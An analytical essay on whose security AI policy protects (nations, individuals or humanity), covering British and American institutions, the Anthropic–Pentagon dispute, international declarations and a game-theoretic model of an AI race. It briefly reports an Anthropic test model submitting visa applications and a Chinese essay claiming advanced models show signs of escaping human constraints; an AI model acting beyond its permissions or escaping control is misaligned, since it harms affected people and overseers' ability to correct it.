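Some warnings describe AI as a rival to humans. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and asked whether people should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Bareis and colleagues trace this sense of rivalry to Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human, and to the games computers have since played against people. They think comparing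 AI with people makes it seem more like a person than it is.

AI would be harder to act against than invading aliens, because people build it, own it and profit from it. Governments cannot stop a dangerous system without closing somebody's data centre or restricting somebody's business. Each government would also like to have the most powerful AI itself. According to *Apocalyptic imaginaries*, people describe both nuclear weapons and military AI either as apocalyptic or as indispensable to a state's survival. A country that accepts both descriptions will fear the technology and still want more of it than its rivals have.

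This may be why the scientists in London presented terrorists and criminals as the threat. Every government already opposes them, much as lawyers once called pirates the enemies of all mankind. Naming a human enemy makes cooperation easier, but it revives Schmitt's worry that people will show no restraint toward those they have placed outside humanity. Focusing on terrorists and criminals also leaves out the risk that an AI escapes the control of a respectable company.

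### Who claims to speak for humanity in 2026

More groups now claim to act for humanity than in 2023, and they often oppose one another. On 16 July 2026, more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders, met in Rome for a gathering centred on an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV. They adopted a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, according to the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration*. The text, British Pugwash's *Rome Declaration*, is titled "Humanity at the Threshold". The participants acknowledged that the unintended consequences of such technologies often fall on people who have no control over them, a point the Russell-Einstein Manifesto had not mentioned. Another campaign, *Red Lines*, has asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do.

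AI companies make decisions that affect everyone without having to claim to represent anyone. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, but their companies have kept building more powerful systems, which exposes everyone to whatever risk there is. In 2000, Adrian Kent objected to physicists deciding how much risk from a particle collider the public should accept, and the same objection applies to these companies.

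Some critics want to take part of that decision away from the companies. In 2023 Russell said developers who cannot show their systems are safe "cannot build or deploy" them, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The London statement of 2026, in the text Tsinghua University published, calls for governments to have early access to systems that might help people make biological weapons, so that developers do not judge the danger alone.

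A nonprofit could also ask a court to stop a company, citing the warning that the company's head had signed. But humanity cannot be a plaintiff, so the nonprofit would probably have to rely on laws that protect particular people, such as consumers. It would then have to present a danger to the whole species as an injury to some of its members.

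## AI policy when the thing protected is a nation, a person or humanity

Governments can deal with a danger before it hurts anyone, whereas a court needs an injured party before it can act. The British and American governments have mostly presented their work on advanced AI as protecting their own nations. Some of that work also protects the rest of humanity, though other parts may increase the danger to everyone.

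### Britain renames its AI institute

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study and test advanced AI. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute overview* described the institute's mission as minimising surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told a security conference in Munich that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. National security and protecting citizens from crime would now be "founding principles" of Britain's approach, according to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. A new team would work with the Home Office on crimes such as using AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

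Neither that announcement nor the speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, contains the word "humanity". Kyle described the dangers as risks to the British people, their way of life, and the country's sovereignty and stability. But he also said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, and that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. An uncontrollable AI would endanger people far from Britain, so the institute's work still covered the subject that matters most to humanity.

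Individuals in Britain lost most from the change. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", yet his department announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. According to The Independent, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had promised in 2023 that it would explore everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, criticised the change in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The institute now had more reason to attend to victims of AI-assisted fraud and less to attend to qualified applicants rejected by biased programs. Those applicants could still go to an equality regulator or a tribunal, but neither has a comparable team of AI scientists.

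The British government still uses the language of national defence after a change of prime minister. In October 2026 ministers announced further measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The AI Security Institute's mission is now broader than national defence, since it aims to give "governments", in the plural, a scientific understanding of the risks (UK government, *AI Security Institute*). A practical test of whom the institute protects is who receives that understanding. Kyle said in Munich that the institute would test models from any country and share the results with Britain's allies, but could not discuss them publicly. A hospital in Kenya using one of those models might therefore never hear of a fault that the British and American governments knew about.

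### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a task force on AI, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It would consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Part of its job is to carry out an accord between the White House and six AI developers, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Trump has called the accord "morally binding".

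The Super Intelligence Force adopted a charter on 15 October that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence official, will build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches and hacks. The president's science advisers will write a report on AI risk covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

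An intelligence chief leads the task force, and its stated audience is American companies, but it also addresses the danger of AI escaping control. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed in June, similarly combines national aims with concern about controlling AI. It seeks "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", and it tells agencies to help companies guard their most advanced AI and to prioritize research on making AI reliable and controllable.

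Trump's later remarks fit a policy of accepting precautions as long as they let the United States keep its lead. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. If the nation is the referent object, a precaution that slows only the United States can itself look like a danger.

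### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use the company's model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Next Web gives this account in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

Both of Anthropic's conditions concern what the state may do to people while defending itself. The June memorandum, which does not name Anthropic, takes the opposite approach by ordering agencies to ensure that no company can disable or alter an AI system on which American forces depend. Someone who puts the security of individuals first could still support this order, because soldiers are individuals too, and a company that switched off their software during a mission could get them killed.

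The memorandum also forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but surveillance can be lawful and still cover nearly everyone. American agencies have bought phone-location records from commercial brokers without a warrant. Until recently they had too few analysts to study the movements of millions of people, and AI could remove that limit. The government can reply that Congress, not an unelected company, should decide what is lawful. This is a good argument about who has authority, but it does not make the people under surveillance safer before Congress acts.

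Anthropic has had mixed results in court. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. The people who might be placed under surveillance were not parties to the dispute.

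Anthropic's condition on surveillance protected only Americans. Human security covers individuals everywhere, so a German or a Pakistani would have the same claim to protection. The condition on autonomous weapons was broader in effect, because most of the people such weapons might kill by mistake would be foreigners.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, object to letting companies judge these risks at all. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that companies and AI safety groups have used talk of an arms race and extinction to lower the standards for military AI. Unreliable models could then kill civilians and soldiers, and adversaries could exploit the models' faults. Here, concern for individuals and concern for the nation support the same policy of keeping a system out of weapons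 until it meets the standards engineers already apply to other dangerous equipment.

Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found the study of risk. Engineers now distinguish individual risk, which is one person's yearly chance of dying, from societal risk, which is the chance of an event that kills many people. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit on individual risk of about one in 10,000 a year. If AI had a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing everybody, each person's risk would be at Starr's limit. An official who considered only individual risk might accept that, even though humanity would face about a 1 per cent chance of extinction every century.

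Starr thought that autocracies and armies gave too much weight to societal risk because they wanted to preserve the regime, and Khlaaf and Myers West see the same tendency in American AI policy. Their concern is fair when "society" means a government. But for extinction, measuring only the risk to individuals leaves out most of what people fear, and Starr recognised that democracies consider both individual and societal risk. Khlaaf and Myers West also call the existential risks "speculative". A test model submitting visa applications is far less serious than human extinction, but governments now have actual incidents of AI misbehaving to investigate.

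### Paris, New York and Beijing

On 9 November 2026, six countries (including France and Canada) and ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

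Some leading American developers signed the Paris Call, so it could improve warnings about American models even without Washington's agreement. An alert about a model that helps people make a virus is useful in every country that receives it. But each signatory can decide when outside testing is appropriate, so the promise is weakest when a test would be expensive or embarrassing.

On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Such a framework comes closer to what a policy for humanity would need, because it would cover all states, including those racing each other. It would also face the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan in 1946, because overseers would have to inspect the facilities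 that rival governments most want to hide.

China's government has talked about protecting humanity from AI more readily than Washington has. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. The same month China's planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*.

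An appeal to humanity can also serve a national interest. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) led the expert group that wrote *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. The report calls for a system centred on the United Nations to protect "the common safety and long-term well-being of all humanity", and criticises export controls as a "zero-sum game". The United States uses such controls to keep its best AI chips from China, so removing them would help China in particular.

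Schmitt would have seen this as proof of cheating, but the argument may be sincere, and one of the two leaders works at Cambridge. A better test of China's position would be whether it accepts a burdensome limit, such as foreign inspectors in its data centres. Most of the report's evidence also concerns harms that fall short of threatening humanity's survival. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh count about 400 AI incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. Over 60 per cent involved problems such as digital security, privacy and a lack of transparency, which mainly harm particular people and organisations.

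### National measures that help or harm everyone

A government can protect humanity even when it acts only in its own interest. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who found warnings about both national and global security in 25 American texts, argue that a measure a state takes for its own security can make other states safer or endanger them. The table sorts their main examples.

| Measure | Why a state might take it for its own sake | Likely effect on everyone else |
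|---|---|---|
| Make AI developers limit their models' help with dangerous biology | Terrorists might attack its people | Safer |
| Tighten checks on orders for dangerous DNA | The same | Safer |
| Guard model weights, the numbers that make a trained AI work | A rival might copy them | Probably safer, because criminals cannot steal them either |
| Race to build more powerful AI | It might gain a military advantage | Less safe, if developers take less care |
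| Attack a rival's data centres | The rival might gain an unbeatable lead | Much less safe, because war could follow |

Safeguards against biological weapons are the clearest case of a shared benefit. An epidemic started by one terrorist can reach any country, and no government wants private groups to have weapons that rival its own. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think national safeguards can become a first step towards international ones, because a government can act alone sooner than it can negotiate a treaty. They point out that states gave up biological weapons programmes for national reasons before they negotiated the 1972 convention. The Soviet Union's secret programme shows the limits of relying on national interest, because its leaders still saw an advantage in such weapons.

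Guarding weights is less certain to help. It keeps a powerful model away from criminals only until another developer publishes one that is about as good. That is a reason to work on the security of openly available models too, which Daws reports is among the priorities for Trump's task force listed by Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Guarding weights also protects the leading country's advantage, which might give that country time to be careful or encourage it to press on.

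The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) looks for policies that would be useful whether AI proves manageable or escapes control. After workshops with more than 300 people, the federation recommended better security for models, incident reporting, and delaying public release of capabilities that favour attackers. It also drew up five questions for officials to ask about any proposal, including which actor is the concern and what evidence would count against the proposal. The list doesn't include whose security the proposal protects. This omission hardly matters for the policies the federation recommends, because a nation, its citizens and humanity would all gain from them. But officials would need to ask whose security is protected by a proposal to race other nations in AI, which can help one nation while harming everyone else.

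Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the effect depends mainly on what a government fears. A government that fears what AI could do will tend to choose the measures at the top of the table, and one that fears a rival will have better AI will tend to choose those at the bottom. Most governments fear both, so their choices depend on how strong each fear is. Trump's June memorandum contains measures of both kinds.

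### Two states deciding whether to race

Imagine two rival states, A and B, that each choose whether to race for more powerful AI or to hold back. A state that races gains 20 points of relative standing, and its rival loses 20. A catastrophe would cost each of them 100 points. Each state that races adds d to the probability of a catastrophe, so if both race the probability is 2d. If d is 0.05, the expected results are:

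| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 0, B 0 | A −25, B +15 |
| **A races** | A +15, B −25 | A −10, B −10 |

If A considers only its own outcome, it does 15 points better by racing, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race. Their gains in standing cancel out, and each ends up 10 points worse off than if both had held back.

Racing changes A's own result by 20 − 100d, so a state that counts only its own result races when d is below 0.20. If a state counts both results, its gain of 20 and its rival's loss of 20 cancel out. That leaves only the combined loss from the added danger, 200d, so the state holds back whenever d is above zero.

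| d | Effect of one state's racing on itself | Effect on both states together | What a state that counts only itself does | Combined loss if both states count only themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +19.9 | −0.2 | Races | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | +15 | −10 | Races | 20 |
| 0.19 | +1 | −38 | Races | 76 |
| 0.25 | −5 | −50 | Holds back | 0 |

The choice of referent object matters most when governments think the danger is moderate, meaning large enough to be worth avoiding but too small to outweigh a national advantage. When the danger is very large, the choice makes no difference, because national interest is enough to stop the race. When the danger is tiny, the choice changes what states do, but little is lost. A danger that is moderate in this sense can still be high. At a d of 0.19, two racing states would create a 38 per cent chance of catastrophe, and each would still be acting in its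 own interest.

This also limits what warnings about AI can achieve. Evidence that tripled both governments' estimate of d, from 0.05 to 0.15, would not change what either did, but evidence that raised it to 0.25 would stop them both, even if neither cared about the other.

A government can reach the same decision at a lower d by changing what it values at home. If it cared about its citizens rather than its rank, the 20 points of standing might be worth only 5 to them, and it would hold back once d passed 0.05. If it also counted future citizens and put the loss from catastrophe at 1,000, it would hold back once d passed 0.005.

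The model omits the benefits of AI, which do not cancel out. Suppose each state's decision to race also gave both states new medicines worth 3 points apiece. That decision would then add 6 points in total and subtract 200d, so even a state that counted both states' points would race when d was below 0.03. The gains in standing also do not cancel out for anyone who thinks it matters who wins, as Aschenbrenner did when he argued that the democracies should lead.

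The model also leaves out the possibility that a state cheats on an agreement, attacks its rival's data centres, or uses a lead to make its AI safer. Each state chooses only once, whereas real governments can hold back for a year and then resume if the other side has not held back. The model also omits other countries, which would suffer in the catastrophe but have no say in the race.

Perhaps the most important fact omitted is that nobody knows d. The American and Chinese governments may have very different estimates, and each learns mostly from its own companies' accidents. The reports that Michael's system collects could therefore make Americans safer if the American government shared them with China, because a Chinese government that learned d was above 0.20 would have its own reason to stop. Nguyen's priorities include dialogue with China, but intelligence agencies usually keep such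 reports secret.
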